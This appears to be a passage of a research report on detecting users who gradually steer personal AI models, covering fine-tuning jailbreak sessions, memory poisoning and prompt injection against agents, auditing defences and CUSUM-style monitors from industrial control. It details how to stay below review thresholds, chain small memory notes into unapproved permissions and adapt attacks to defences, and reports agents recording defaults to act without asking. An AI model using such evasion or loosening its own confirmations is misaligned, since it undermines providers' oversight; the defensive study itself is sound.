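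Antonelli and colleagues tested the detector on four small models. Each model trained for five steps on a few examples supplied with a request, answered the request, and then returned to its original weights. The researchers used half of the requests to set a threshold for each model and tested it on the rest. The detector flagged every request with harmful examples and at most 2% of those with harmless ones.

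At a false-alarm rate of 2% per update, 64% of honest users who update their models weekly would set off the alarm at least once in 50 weeks, assuming false alarms are independent. Antonelli and colleagues also caution that the method depends on keeping the list secret. Someone who knew or guessed its contents could probably evade the detector.

Feng and colleagues applied the same calculation to their Qwen3-8B sessions in two ways. A cumulative trigger compared the adapter at the start of the session with the adapter after all 11 updates. A per-update trigger compared the adapter before and after each update and used the highest of the 11 scores.

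They began with Antonelli and colleagues' threshold for this model. They then chose new thresholds using half of the sessions, allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 2%, 5% or 10%, and tested them on the other half.

| Comparison | Threshold | Attack sessions flagged | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last state | 0.770 (original) | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| First and last state | 0.736 (up to 2%, 5% or 10%) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 200 |
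| Each update | 0.770 (original) | 80% of 100 | 81% of 400 |
| Each update | 1.363 (up to 2%) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 200 |
| Each update | 1.162 (up to 5%) | 6 of 50 | 5 of 200 |
| Each update | 1.153 (up to 10%) | 6 of 50 | 6 of 200 |

The comparison of first and last states missed every attack, including the 73 that got a harmful answer on the first attempt. No threshold that kept false alarms to 10% or less caught any of the attack sessions used for calibration.

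At the original threshold, the per-update version flagged almost the same share of attack and benign sessions, so an alarm didn't help the provider tell them apart. One reason is that it had 11 chances to fire in each session. If those chances were independent, a false-alarm rate of 14% per update would flag 81% of benign sessions. With the looser of the recalibrated thresholds, it flagged 12% of attack sessions and about 3% of benign ones, which is slightly better than guessing but still misses most attacks.

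### Why the total change looked small

The cumulative version used the right reference state, the adapter at the start of the session. It failed because its score averaged over 100 questions, so a change in one could hardly affect it. The updates mainly made the model more willing to answer the harmful request from that session and had little effect on its answers to other harmful requests.

A simplified case shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that the perplexity of k answers out of n falls by the same amount x, and that the others do not change. The mean drop is then xk/n, and the standard deviation is approximately x·√(k(n − k))/n. When one is divided by the other, x cancels:

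d ≈ √(k/(n − k))

The score, d, depends only on how many answers changed, not on how much they changed. If one answer in 100 becomes far more likely, d is about 0.10. At least 38 of the 100 would have to change for d to exceed the threshold of 0.770.

The detector worked for Antonelli and colleagues, presumably because training on several harmful examples made their models generally more compliant, which lowered the perplexity of many answers at once. A user who wants one particular behaviour has no reason to cause such a broad change.

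The list very probably already included the behaviour that each session was aiming for, because both the 100 requests and the 100 reference pairs came from JailbreakBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Averaging across the list hid the change in that behaviour, so adding more questions would not have solved the problem. A provider could also look at the largest individual changes, but with 100 questions, some are likely to show a large change by chance.

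Ordinary safety tests would also have had trouble detecting the change. Feng and colleagues gave the updated Qwen3-8B models harmful requests in a fresh conversation. With one answer per request, a model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 8% for the request from its own session and averaged 2.1% for the other 99. A reviewer who put all 100 requests to one updated model would therefore expect about two harmful answers, compared with one from the original model, and could not distinguish that difference from chance.

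Reviewers would do better to take their test questions from the user's own history. When Feng and colleagues gave each model the request from its own session ten times, at least one answer was harmful in 35% of cases, up from 5% before the updates. When they also restored the conversation, this rose to 85%, although a model without any updates already reached 67% with its own conversation. Testing the adapter without the conversation can therefore greatly underestimate how likely the model is to give its user a harmful answer.

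### From one session to a year of updates

The service in this study deleted each adapter at the end of the session, so the results don't show whether the effects of hundreds of updates would build up over months or fade as the model learned from other conversations. All four models were small, and larger models may respond differently to the same training. The researchers tested the perplexity detector on only one of the four.

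Feng and colleagues also tried two kinds of session that avoid openly harmful text until the last message. Updates brought no consistent gain in either. In the first, the success rate over ten tries fell by as much as 16 points or rose by as much as 4, depending on the model. In the second, no measure changed by more than 2.5 points.

This is encouraging for screening, because the sessions that benefited from updates were the ones with messages a screen could detect. However, the service learned from only four messages in each of these sessions, compared with 11 in the main experiment, and a patient user of a personal model could supply thousands.

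## Personal agents with long-term memory: honest change and deliberate steering

Written memory is easier to review than an adapter because a reviewer can read it. If an agent's notes include the line "send invoices without asking", the reviewer can see what changed without running a test. But the line doesn't show why the user wanted the change. They may be busy and trust the agent, or they may be working towards an agent that the provider would never have approved. Experiments on agents with text memories show that it is hard to tell these two users apart, but that a reviewer can still do a lot without knowing which is which.

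### Routine requests that loosen an agent's limits

In May 2026, Xu and colleagues published ULSPB, a benchmark for harmful changes that build up in an agent's memory during ordinary use. They ran it on OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its long-term state in text files. MEMORY.md holds lasting memories, AGENTS.md holds basic instructions, and TOOLS.md holds tool-use habits. Other files describe the agent's identity and style, the user, and recent events.

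The benchmark has 350 settings. Xu and colleagues combined seven conversation patterns, such as dropping confirmations or widening tool use, with five kinds of work and two languages, English and Chinese. This gave them 70 routine conversations of 24 turns each, with no attacker. They also made four versions of each conversation with a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the agent reads. The planted item looks like a tool's output, a summary of old logs, a recommended skill or a piece of web content.

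In one routine conversation, a user preparing for a team meeting told the agent to do small tasks directly instead of asking each time. The user later extended this to similar tasks, asked the agent to write down its new defaults, and applied the same approach to expenses, weekly plans and status reports. A busy person might make any of these requests. The agent edited MEMORY.md in 13 of the 24 turns and added 69 lines in total, including instructions to act first and to carry this behaviour into later sessions.

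Xu and colleagues measure such changes with a Harm Score. A program searches the lines added to each file for looser authorization (A), wider tool use (T) and unchecked autonomy (U). It rates each from 0 to 3 by matching fixed patterns of words, and adds a point, up to the maximum of 3, if the text makes the change a lasting default. The score for one file is

file score = w·(A + T + U)/3

The weight w is 3 for core files such as MEMORY.md, 2 for files about identity and the user, and 1 for short-term notes and operating context. The Harm Score is the sum of the scores of all changed files. In the conversation about the team meeting, MEMORY.md received 3 on every rating, so its score was 9, the maximum for a single file.

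The table gives the average scores for the four language models that Xu and colleagues used to run the agent.

| Model | Routine conversations | Range across the four injected versions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.03–4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.03–5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 5.73–7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66–4.96 |

For every model, the routine score lies within the range of the injected scores. But each injected version contains the whole routine conversation plus one planted instruction, so the comparison shows that the instruction adds little to the conversation's effect. It does not show that routine chat is as harmful as an injection on its own.

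The word "routine" also needs qualification, because GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations under instructions that allowed the messages to "gradually reflect the behavioral drift" of the chosen pattern. The simulated users therefore push in one direction for 24 turns, much as a steering user would. This makes the benchmark more informative about steering than its lack of an attacker suggests, but less informative about how often ordinary users loosen their agents' limits. Xu and colleagues also built 50 conversations from real users' messages. These conversations scored lower on all four models, but still far enough above zero to concern the researchers.

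If two users both sent the 24 messages about the team meeting and the agent wrote the same 69 lines for each, their Harm Scores would be the same, even if one user wanted fewer interruptions and the other wanted an agent without safeguards.

A provider could still use the Harm Score as a cumulative trigger, since it can compare the current files with a reference state. But the score counts only added or rewritten lines, so deleting "ask before sending email" would not raise it. The score also depends on wording and language. With GPT-5.4, the agent averaged 7.23 in English and 3.82 in Chinese, while Kimi and Grok scored higher in Chinese. A single limit would therefore be stricter for some users than for others. In a small check with seven human annotators and 40 memory changes, the score caught 87% of the changes that most annotators considered risky, but it also flagged many that they considered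 minor.

### Auditing each change before the agent keeps it

Xu and colleagues' defence, StateGuard, checks each change to the protected files before it becomes permanent. It sends the change, along with the current message, to another language model, the auditor. If the auditor flags the change as one that could make the agent's future behaviour more dangerous, StateGuard restores the earlier text.

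The researchers compared a general instruction, which covers only future harm, with a targeted one that lists the three kinds of loosening. They also compared a single auditor with a majority vote among three models from different companies. Their baseline was a filter that rejects text with high perplexity. The ranges in the table cover the four agent models.

| Defence | Remaining Harm Score | Harmless changes rolled back | Risky changes kept |
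|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 4.04–6.33 | 1–9% | 90–96% |
| General instruction, one auditor | 0.11–0.95 | 54–60% | 14–17% |
| General instruction, three auditors | 0.02–0.47 | 52–61% | 10–13% |
| Targeted instruction, one auditor | 0.11–0.37 | 48–59% | 7–8% |
| Targeted instruction, three auditors | 0.03–0.14 | 49–61% | 4–5% |

The perplexity filter failed because the risky notes were fluent, ordinary sentences. The best version of StateGuard kept only one risky change in 20 or 25, but it also removed between 49% and 61% of the harmless ones, depending on the agent model. This makes the near-zero Harm Scores less impressive, because a defence that rolled back every change would score exactly zero.

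The error rate is high partly because the targeted instruction requires the auditor to reject any change so ambiguous that it cannot confidently rule out a future risk. Xu and colleagues consider this acceptable because a harmful note can affect every later session. They suggest that an agent could ask the user to confirm a doubtful change instead of deleting it. This would help an honest user who never meant to give permanent permission, but a user who is deliberately steering the agent would confirm the change.

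A steering user can also keep trying. If the auditors miss 5% of risky changes and each miss is independent, a user who attempts 50 such changes has a 92% chance of getting at least one into memory. A provider could make this harder by recording rejected changes, but honest users would have long records too, because StateGuard rejects many harmless changes.

The auditor sees only the latest change, so it can miss harm that arises from a combination of changes. Suppose a reviewed memory allows an agent to reschedule internal meetings without asking. Over the next year, the user has it note, one at a time, that various clients count as internal. Each note looks like a plain fact, which the targeted instruction treats as safe unless it relaxes a control. The agent can then move client meetings without asking, although no single note gave it that permission. StateGuard is in effect a per-update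 trigger that measures meaning instead of distance, and many small changes can get past it just as they can get past a distance-based trigger.

A provider could close part of this gap by periodically giving the auditor the full difference between the current memory and the reference state. Xu and colleagues do not report testing this. Their audits cost less than $0.004 per run, so price would probably not be the main obstacle. An auditor may find it harder to notice how twenty notes interact than to judge one, and a long list of honest changes gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

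### A limit on telling genuine changes from planted ones

StateGuard judges what a change might do. Another approach is to judge whether the change reflects what the user wants. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, September 2026) describes an agent that has recorded a preference for detailed technical answers and then reads that the user wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be joking. An outsider may also have planted the sentence in a document.

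A simple rule could decide from two facts. One is recency, the time since anything last confirmed the old preference. The other is the source of the new claim, such as a message from the user, a document or a tool. Hossain and colleagues proved a limit on every rule that uses only this information. Let F be the probability that the rule accepts a planted claim, and let R be the probability that it rejects a genuine one. Against the adversary who imitates genuine changes best,

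F + R ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the smallest total variation distance that an adversary can achieve between planted and genuine claims, judged by recency and source. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The better the adversary's imitation, the more errors the rule must make, either accepting planted claims or rejecting genuine ones.

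The rule accepts genuine claims with probability 1 − R and planted claims with probability F. Acceptance is a single event, so these two probabilities cannot differ by more than the distance between the distributions. Therefore 1 − R − F ≤ δ, which rearranges to the bound. If the imitation is perfect, δ is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 1. A provider could do equally well by tossing a coin, which gives F = 0.5 and R = 0.5.

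To see how tight the limit is in practice, Hossain and colleagues matched 480 planted claims with 480 genuine ones on similar topics. They estimated a distance of 0.34 for the attacks in this set, so the error rates of any such rule should add up to at least about 66%. A rule that trusted only the user's own messages accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine ones, a total of about 66%. It rejected so many genuine claims because some reached the agent indirectly, for example in a summary.

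### What history and questions add

Hossain and colleagues also proved that using the full interaction history never increases the lowest achievable error against a given adversary, because a rule can ignore any history that doesn't help. History helps when claims with the same recency and source have different backgrounds, such as when one follows weeks of related remarks and another contradicts everything the user has said. On the matched claims, a classifier using the full history was right 83.5% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of claim. Its two error rates sum to 0.33, half the minimum for rules that use only recency and source.

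An agent can also ask the user. Suppose that genuine and planted claims are equally common. Asking every time is better than never asking if

κ + ε < e

where κ is the cost of the interruption, measured against the cost of a wrong decision, ε is the probability that the answer is wrong, and e is the error rate of the best rule that doesn't ask. Using only recency and source, e was about 0.33 on the matched claims. In the main simulations, 8% of the answers were wrong, and Hossain and colleagues estimated the cost of a question at 0.094, for a total of 0.174. They caution that they measured this cost on a different scale from the one in the theorem, so the comparison is only a rough indication that asking is worthwhile.

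CAPTURE, a system built on these ideas, uses a small language model to turn each event into a claim with a scope and an expected duration. A second component then decides whether to keep the old preference, replace it, add a new one, limit a preference to one context, quarantine the claim or ask the user. A quarantined claim does not affect the agent's answers and expires after 14 days unless other evidence supports it.

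Preferences also fade at different speeds. Before any learned adjustment, a stable value loses half its weight in about 69 days, a preference tied to one context in seven days, and a temporary goal in 33 hours. To overwrite a stable value, the system needs confident evidence from the user in two separate sessions, or three times in one session. This prevents a single sentence from overwriting a stable value, but a user can easily meet the requirement by repeating themselves over a year.

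### CAPTURE on 96 simulated users

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 480 episodes from 96 simulated users who were not in its training data. The episodes had 12 to 20 turns and included 132 genuine changes and 192 poisoning attempts. An attempt succeeded if a planted claim entered the memory and then influenced an answer. The last column of the table shows the success rate when the attacker had a copy of the defence's trained weights and used it to choose the wording.

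| System | Poisoning success | Genuine changes followed | Poisoning success, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent information | 51.6% | 85.7% | Not tested |
| Trusts only the user's channel | 20.0% | 74.1% | 22.1% |
| Transformer with the same training labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 27.9% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 24.7% |

Against the fixed attacks, CAPTURE allowed far less poisoning than the system that favoured recent information and followed nearly as many genuine changes. The transformer in the table, a standard neural network trained on the same labels, came close, so most of this advantage came from training on labelled examples. An adaptive attacker succeeded against CAPTURE more than twice as often as the fixed attacks did. CAPTURE was then no more secure than simply trusting the user's channel, although it still followed more genuine changes.

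Language models generated the simulated users and attacks, so Hossain and colleagues treat the figures as comparisons between systems, not as estimates for real use. Twelve outside testers wrote 240 new attacks, of which 18.3% succeeded. The researchers also planted claims in the histories of 40 volunteers who had used an assistant for two to three weeks, and 12% of these attacks succeeded (95% interval: 7% to 18%).

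In the attacks most relevant to steering, the user pasted in text written by the attacker, so the planted claim arrived in the user's own messages. These attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against the rule that trusted the user's channel. Against CAPTURE they succeeded 17.5% of the time, or 38.1% when the attacker adapted, and they made up about half of all successful attacks on it.

A further 21% of the successful attacks were slow, repeating a small shift over many turns. Hossain and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem, because such an attack is designed to look like gradual honest change. CAPTURE adapted to gradual honest change better than five simpler systems did, but to do so it has to learn from a series of small, consistent signals, which a slow attack also supplies.

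### When the attacker owns the memory

CAPTURE's theory assumes that the attacker cannot pose as the user or tamper with the answers to clarifying questions. Neither assumption holds when the user is the one steering the agent, because that user is already authenticated and answers the questions personally. The agent also trusts the user's claims more than those from any other source.

Giving a rule the user's full history may not help either, because the proof of the bound holds for any information the rule might use. If a steering user produces the same record as an honest user who has changed their mind, the distance between them is zero, and no rule can tell them apart better than chance. Hossain and colleagues don't apply the theorem to users who own the memory, but this result follows directly from their proof.

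However, perfect imitation also limits what the steering user can achieve. If their record matches an honest user's, the resulting memory will match too, apart from chance differences. The provider has no safety reason to reject that memory if it would pass review, and should reject it if it would fail, no matter who produced it. Imitation can hide the user's motives but not what the agent ends up being allowed to do, so reviewers can judge the agent without first settling what its user intended.

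One part of CAPTURE already works this way. A separate program scores the risk of every possible answer, and the memory cannot change the highest risk it allows. In a test with harmful requests, attacks succeeded 8% of the time with this limit and 23% without it. The limit would apply equally to a user who steers the agent, but it covers only dangers that the program recognizes in a single answer, so it might miss an agent that has learned to move client meetings without permission.

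### Fake drift in data streams

Researchers tried to separate honest from hostile change before language-model agents became common. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) studied this problem in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, which covers classifiers that learn from a continuous stream of data, such as sensor readings or network traffic. "Concept drift" is a change in the patterns the classifier has to learn, and a drift detector signals when the classifier should retrain. An attacker can inject data that imitates drift, so that the classifier learns a false pattern or fails to follow a real one.

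Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent data and uses it to reconstruct each new batch. It tracks the trend in the reconstruction error and signals drift when one batch's trend no longer helps predict the next batch's. To resist poisoning, it reduces the influence of extreme examples on its own training and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

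They tested it on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million items. In one experiment, they gave 5% to 25% of the items false labels. With their detector, a classifier stayed more accurate than with any of five existing detectors, and its accuracy did not drop sharply on any stream. Their summary measure is harder to interpret because its formula gives the share of accuracy lost, but they treat higher values as better in their tables.

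A second experiment inserted between 10 and 100 coherent false patterns, each 250 items long, into the data streams. The new detector again did best, and the existing detectors did much worse than they had with false labels. Because 100 patterns total 25,000 items, only 2.5% of the shortest streams, a small amount of consistent false data was more damaging than a large amount of random error. Data from a user steering a model would also be consistent.

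Korycki and Krawczyk's method assumes that real drift becomes more prominent as the stream continues, while hostile data arrive periodically and usually make up a small portion of it. This is reasonable for a stream with many contributors. But a user steering a personal model supplies its whole stream and doesn't stop, so by this standard their changes would count as real drift and the model should adapt to them.

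### How many alarms would come from steering users

Suppose that a provider nevertheless found a trigger that responded differently to the two kinds of user. If 1 user in 10,000 steers, and the trigger catches 90% of them with false alarms for 1% of honest users, a million users would produce these results:

| | Users | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

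Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms come from steering users, or about 1 in 112. The rates are invented, but the same thing happens whenever steering is much rarer than false alarms. In general, if a fraction p of users steer, the trigger catches a fraction c of them and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that come from steering users is

p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

Catching more steering users would hardly change this share. Even a trigger that caught all of them would be right only once in 101 alarms. For half the alarms to come from steering users, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. The provider could lower the rate that far by raising the trigger's limit, but the trigger would then miss larger changes than it does now.

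Real detectors have been far less accurate than this. One flagged benign and attack chat sessions at almost the same rate. If StateGuard's best version, with a 59% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, judged one change per user, about 1 alarm in 6,200 would come from a steering user.

A second test on the flagged users could help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, 81 steering users and 100 honest ones would remain flagged. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest user whose life has changed a great deal would probably set off both tests.

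When only 1 in 112 alarms comes from deliberate steering, a provider should not treat an alarm as evidence of bad intent or suspend the account because of it. But many of the other 111 alarms may justify a review. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, users with no hostile aim ended up with agents that acted before asking, and those agents may need correcting as much as deliberately steered ones.

If reviewers look for unacceptable agents instead of steering users, the relevant base rate is the share of agents that have become unacceptable for any reason. Suppose this share is 1 in 100, and the trigger again catches 90% of unacceptable agents and falsely flags 1% of the rest. Among a million agents, it would flag 9,000 that need correction and 9,900 that do not, so nearly half of the reviews would find a real problem.

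## Industrial control systems: tests that remember past deviations

Even if a trigger cannot show which users are steering, a provider can work out how far any of them could move a model without setting off the trigger. Engineers who protect water plants and power grids ask the same question about their alarms. In *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) measure how much harm an attacker can still do if they know the detector and its threshold and always stay just below the alarm. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker makes smaller changes.

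### Stateless and stateful tests

Their detectors predict each sensor reading from earlier readings, and the better versions also use the controller's commands. For example, if a tank's inlet valve is open, the water level should rise at a known rate. The residual, r, is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction.

A stateless test looks at each residual alone and raises an alarm if its size, |r|, exceeds a limit. A per-update trigger for a personal model works the same way. A stateful test also takes account of earlier residuals, so a long run of small deviations can set it off. The best-known example is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running total, S, and after every reading

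S becomes max(0, S + |r| − d)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold T, and S then restarts from zero. The constant d is an allowance for ordinary deviations. With d = 0.2 and T = 2, a residual of 0.9 adds 0.7 to S, so three in a row bring S from zero to 2.1 and raise the alarm. A residual of 0.1 lowers S by 0.1, so a run of small residuals gradually cancels the effect of earlier deviations.

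When Urbina and colleagues surveyed earlier work on detecting attacks, they found that the vast majority of it used stateless tests.

### How far each trigger lets a model move

Suppose a review trigger raises an alarm whenever a single update to a personal model is larger than L. A user who makes k updates without an alarm can then move the model by at most kL.

Under CUSUM, the new total is never less than S + |r| − d, which means that

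|r| ≤ d + (new S − old S)

Adding this up over k updates leaves only the difference between the last S and the first. Since S never starts below zero and never ends above T,

total movement ≤ kd + T

A cap on the distance from the reference state allows a distance of at most C, however many updates the user makes. The table uses L = 1, d = 0.2, T = 2 and C = 10.

| Updates (k) | Per-update trigger | CUSUM | Cap |
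|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 units | 4 units | 10 units |
| 50 | 50 units | 12 units | 10 units |
| 500 | 500 units | 102 units | 10 units |

CUSUM cuts the movement possible in 50 updates from 50 units to 12, but it slows steering without stopping it. In the long run, d matters far more than T, because the user can move the model by d with every update but by T only once. Halving T reduces the possible movement by one unit however long the user continues, while halving d reduces it by 5 units over 50 updates and 50 units over 500.

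One way to reach 12 units is a single update of 2.2 units followed by 49 updates of 0.2. The first update is more than twice the per-update limit of 1, so a provider that adopts CUSUM should keep the per-update trigger too.

Because CUSUM adds up magnitudes, it also flags users who wander back and forth. If someone's updates alternate between 0.9 units in one direction and 0.9 in the other, CUSUM raises an alarm at the third update, just as it would for a user who pushed steadily in one direction. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) lists a two-sided version that keeps one total for positive residuals and another for negative ones. For the wandering user, each total rises to 0.7 and then falls back to zero without raising an alarm, while a steady push still raises one at the third update.

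A model with thousands of weights can move in many directions, so plus and minus are not enough. Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, describe a test called MEWMA (multivariate exponentially weighted moving average), which treats each residual as a vector and keeps a running average:

G becomes βr + (1 − β)G

Residuals that point in opposite directions cancel out, and those that point the same way build up. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old residuals fade. The alarm depends on the length of G.

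### Setting the allowance for honest change

The allowance d has to exceed the average size of honest change. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) proved that a CUSUM total stays bounded in normal operation if d is above the average of the values it sums. In the paper's simulation, the total stayed bounded with d 5% above that average, but with d 5% below it the total kept growing, which would eventually take it past any threshold.

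Suppose honest updates average 0.3 units and the provider sets d at 0.2. The total then rises by about 0.1 per update, and a typical honest user sets off the alarm about every 20 updates. With 100 million models and weekly updates, that would produce about five million needless reviews a week. Raising d to 0.4 would prevent these reviews, but a steering user could then move the model 22 units in 50 updates instead of 12.

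Once d is above the honest average, a provider can reach the same false-alarm rate with a small d and a large T or with a large d and a small T. Murguia and Ruths calculated both for a chemical reactor with three sensors, using a version of CUSUM that adds up squared residuals. To keep false alarms at about 2%, they needed T = 12.3 when d was 3.15, and T = 4.1 when d was 6. Over 50 readings, an undetected attacker's squared residuals could add up to about 170 with the small d and 304 with the large one. The small d allows less total deviation from the third reading onwards, so it suits a provider mainly concerned about gradual steering.

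### Harm per unit of time instead of a detection rate

Researchers usually judge a detector by the share of attacks it catches at a given false-alarm rate. No detector catches an attacker who always stays below its threshold, so this measure can't be used to compare detectors against such attackers.

Urbina and colleagues used a room-sized testbed that purifies water in six stages to show how misleading a detection rate can be. One stage keeps the water close to pH 7, and water below pH 5 would damage the filters and pipes. The stateful test caught all the attacks they tried that did not adapt to the detector. But when the detector relied on a linear model of the plant, an attacker who did adapt could push the water below pH 5 in less than three minutes without raising an alarm. The most detailed model they tried delayed this to more than five minutes, but an adaptive attacker with enough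 time could still succeed against every model they tried.

They therefore propose a metric with two parts. One is the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause. The other is the expected time between false alarms, which they estimate by running the detector in normal operation and dividing the duration by the number of alarms. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but allows a larger undetected deviation, so each detector produces a curve. A detector is better if it allows a smaller deviation for the same time between false alarms.

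This suits personal models because the steering user is patient and may know the limits. The provider can treat the harm figure as a speed and compare it with the distance to the nearest unacceptable behaviour. The time between false alarms is also easier to interpret than a rate, since a rate of 0.1% means little unless the provider knows how often the test runs. If each of 100 million models raised one false alarm every two years, the provider would have almost a million reviews a week, even though that frequency sounds tolerable for a single user.

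### Results from a testbed, a working plant and simulations

In another stage of the testbed, a controller stops filling a tank when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres. The tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so to cause a spill an attacker has to hide a gap of 0.3 metres between the reported level and the real one. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks against each kind of test, and the attacks lasted 40 minutes on average. The stateless test allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. CUSUM, with d = 0.002, prevented overflow at a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

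The 170 minutes is a rough estimate because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would have contained only about three false alarms. The detector checks the level once a second, so 170 minutes between false alarms means one in about 10,200 checks. That is close to the rate of one in 10,000 in the earlier staffing example. At that rate, the tank's operators would hear a false alarm several times a day, while the owner of a personal model with weekly updates would wait about 200 years for one.

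The researchers also recorded network traffic at a large working US water facility with more than 100 controllers. They calculated how much undetected ten-minute attacks could have changed the recorded signals, without attacking the facility itself. The stateless test would have let an attacker shift a reading by the full threshold at every step. With CUSUM, the attacker could shift it only by d per step once S had reached T, so raising T made little further difference.

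Predicting a signal using a closely related one reduced the possible deviation further. The facility had 4,310 pairs of significantly correlated signals, and the tested pair moved almost in unison. However, this protection depends on the attacker controlling only one signal of the pair, and a user who steers their own model controls all the data.

In simulations of a power grid that should run at 60 hertz, CUSUM again did better than the stateless test, except when the thresholds were so low that false alarms came about every two seconds (0.04 minutes). The stateless test was then stricter, because its limit can be set below d, the deviation that CUSUM allows at each step however low T is. A per-update limit of 0.1 would likewise be stricter than CUSUM with d = 0.2, but nearly every honest update would set it off.

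The quality of the prediction mattered even more than the choice of test. A model that accounted for the controller's commands reduced the largest undetected deviation about tenfold compared with one that used only past readings.

The simulations also compared two kinds of controller. With one that reacts only to the current error, an attacker who interfered with the machinery could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz indefinitely. The other also adds up past errors and pushes back harder the longer they last. It returned the frequency to 60 hertz, although the attacker could still cause a brief large deviation. It gave no lasting protection when the attacker falsified the readings it relied on. A provider could similarly pull a personal model back towards its reference state more strongly the longer it has been away, but that would also undo honest changes.

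### CUSUM and chi-squared tests compared

The most common stateless test is the chi-squared test. It squares each sensor's residual, scales it by the sensor's ordinary variation and adds up the results, with a correction when the sensors' errors are related. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares this test with CUSUM and with windowed versions that add up the last few values. The comparison used a chemical reactor with three sensors and allowed false alarms on 5% of readings.

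The table converts their thresholds into the largest deviation an attacker could repeat at every reading without triggering an alarm. The last row shows the same calculation for MEWMA, using the formula from Porter and colleagues with β = 0.1. Ordinary noise typically has a length of 1.73.

| Test | Largest steady deviation | Relative to CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, one reading | 2.79 | 1.61 |
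| Chi-squared, window of 4 | 2.29 | 1.32 |
| Chi-squared, window of 50 | 1.90 | 1.09 |
| CUSUM | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| MEWMA | 0.64 | 0.37 |

A long window does nearly as well as CUSUM, and Tunga and colleagues proved that the two become equal as the window grows. CUSUM's advantage over the single-reading test is moderate at this false-alarm rate but grows when false alarms must be rarer. At a rate of one in 10,000, the single-reading test would allow a steady deviation about 2.6 times as large as CUSUM would, because its threshold has to rise while CUSUM's d can stay the same. CUSUM would need a higher T, but the attacker can exploit that increase only once.

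CUSUM cannot keep a steady push below the size of ordinary noise, because d has to be larger than that. MEWMA can, because noise in random directions mostly cancels out and a steady push doesn't. This is a strong argument for measuring direction as well as size. But like the direction test for face templates, MEWMA would also flag honest users who change steadily.

CUSUM loses its advantage when the operator tolerates very frequent false alarms. Tunga and colleagues put the crossover at a false-alarm rate of about 40%, above which the chi-squared tests are stricter. Murguia and Ruths give 63% for a system with two sensors, but their formula yields 37%. These rates are far too high for practical use. An operator is more likely to lose the advantage by setting d too high. In Murguia and Ruths' reactor simulation, d was twice its minimum, and the chi-squared test allowed a deviation only 28%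 larger than CUSUM did.

Murguia and Ruths also point out that an attacker needs to know the current value of S to use up all of T at once. A steering user would find S hard to reconstruct, since it depends on every update so far. They could instead keep each update below d, which requires knowing only d, unless the provider changes the limits at random.

### Deviations that these tests miss

An attacker who sets off some alarms can do more harm than one who sets off none. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) considers an attacker who sets off alarms exactly as often as normal operation does. If 5% of readings usually raise a false alarm, this attacker makes 5% of the falsified readings exceed the threshold. A test with a single threshold raises the same alarm however far a reading exceeds it, so those deviations can be arbitrarily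 large.

The strategy works only if operators ignore individual alarms. A provider might be tempted to ignore them when, as in the earlier example, only 1 alarm in 112 comes from a steering user. If reviewers cannot look at every alarm, they should start with the updates that exceeded the limit by the most. The provider should also not restart S until somebody has reviewed the model, because each restart lets the user raise S to T again.

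Other attacks keep the residuals at an ordinary size but arrange them in a pattern. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes simulations of a ground vehicle in which two such attacks did not change the alarm rates of CUSUM or a stateless test. Tests of whether the residuals looked random did respond, each to a different pattern. CUSUM caught a third attack that satisfied the randomness tests, so the two kinds of test complement each other in a vehicle. Randomness tests would be less useful for personal models because honest changes in a person's interests are not random either.

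Porter and colleagues tested another addition, dynamic watermarking, on a Segway robot. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands and checks that the sensor readings respond to it. This caught attacks that the chi-squared test, CUSUM and MEWMA all missed. The method requires knowing in advance how the system should respond to a command, and nobody knows this for a user's preferences.

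### What a provider has instead of physics

The water level in the tank rises by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. This equation predicts the level so accurately that d could be 0.002, while the attacker needed a gap of 0.3 metres. Review triggers for personal AI models have no such equation for predicting what a user will want next month.

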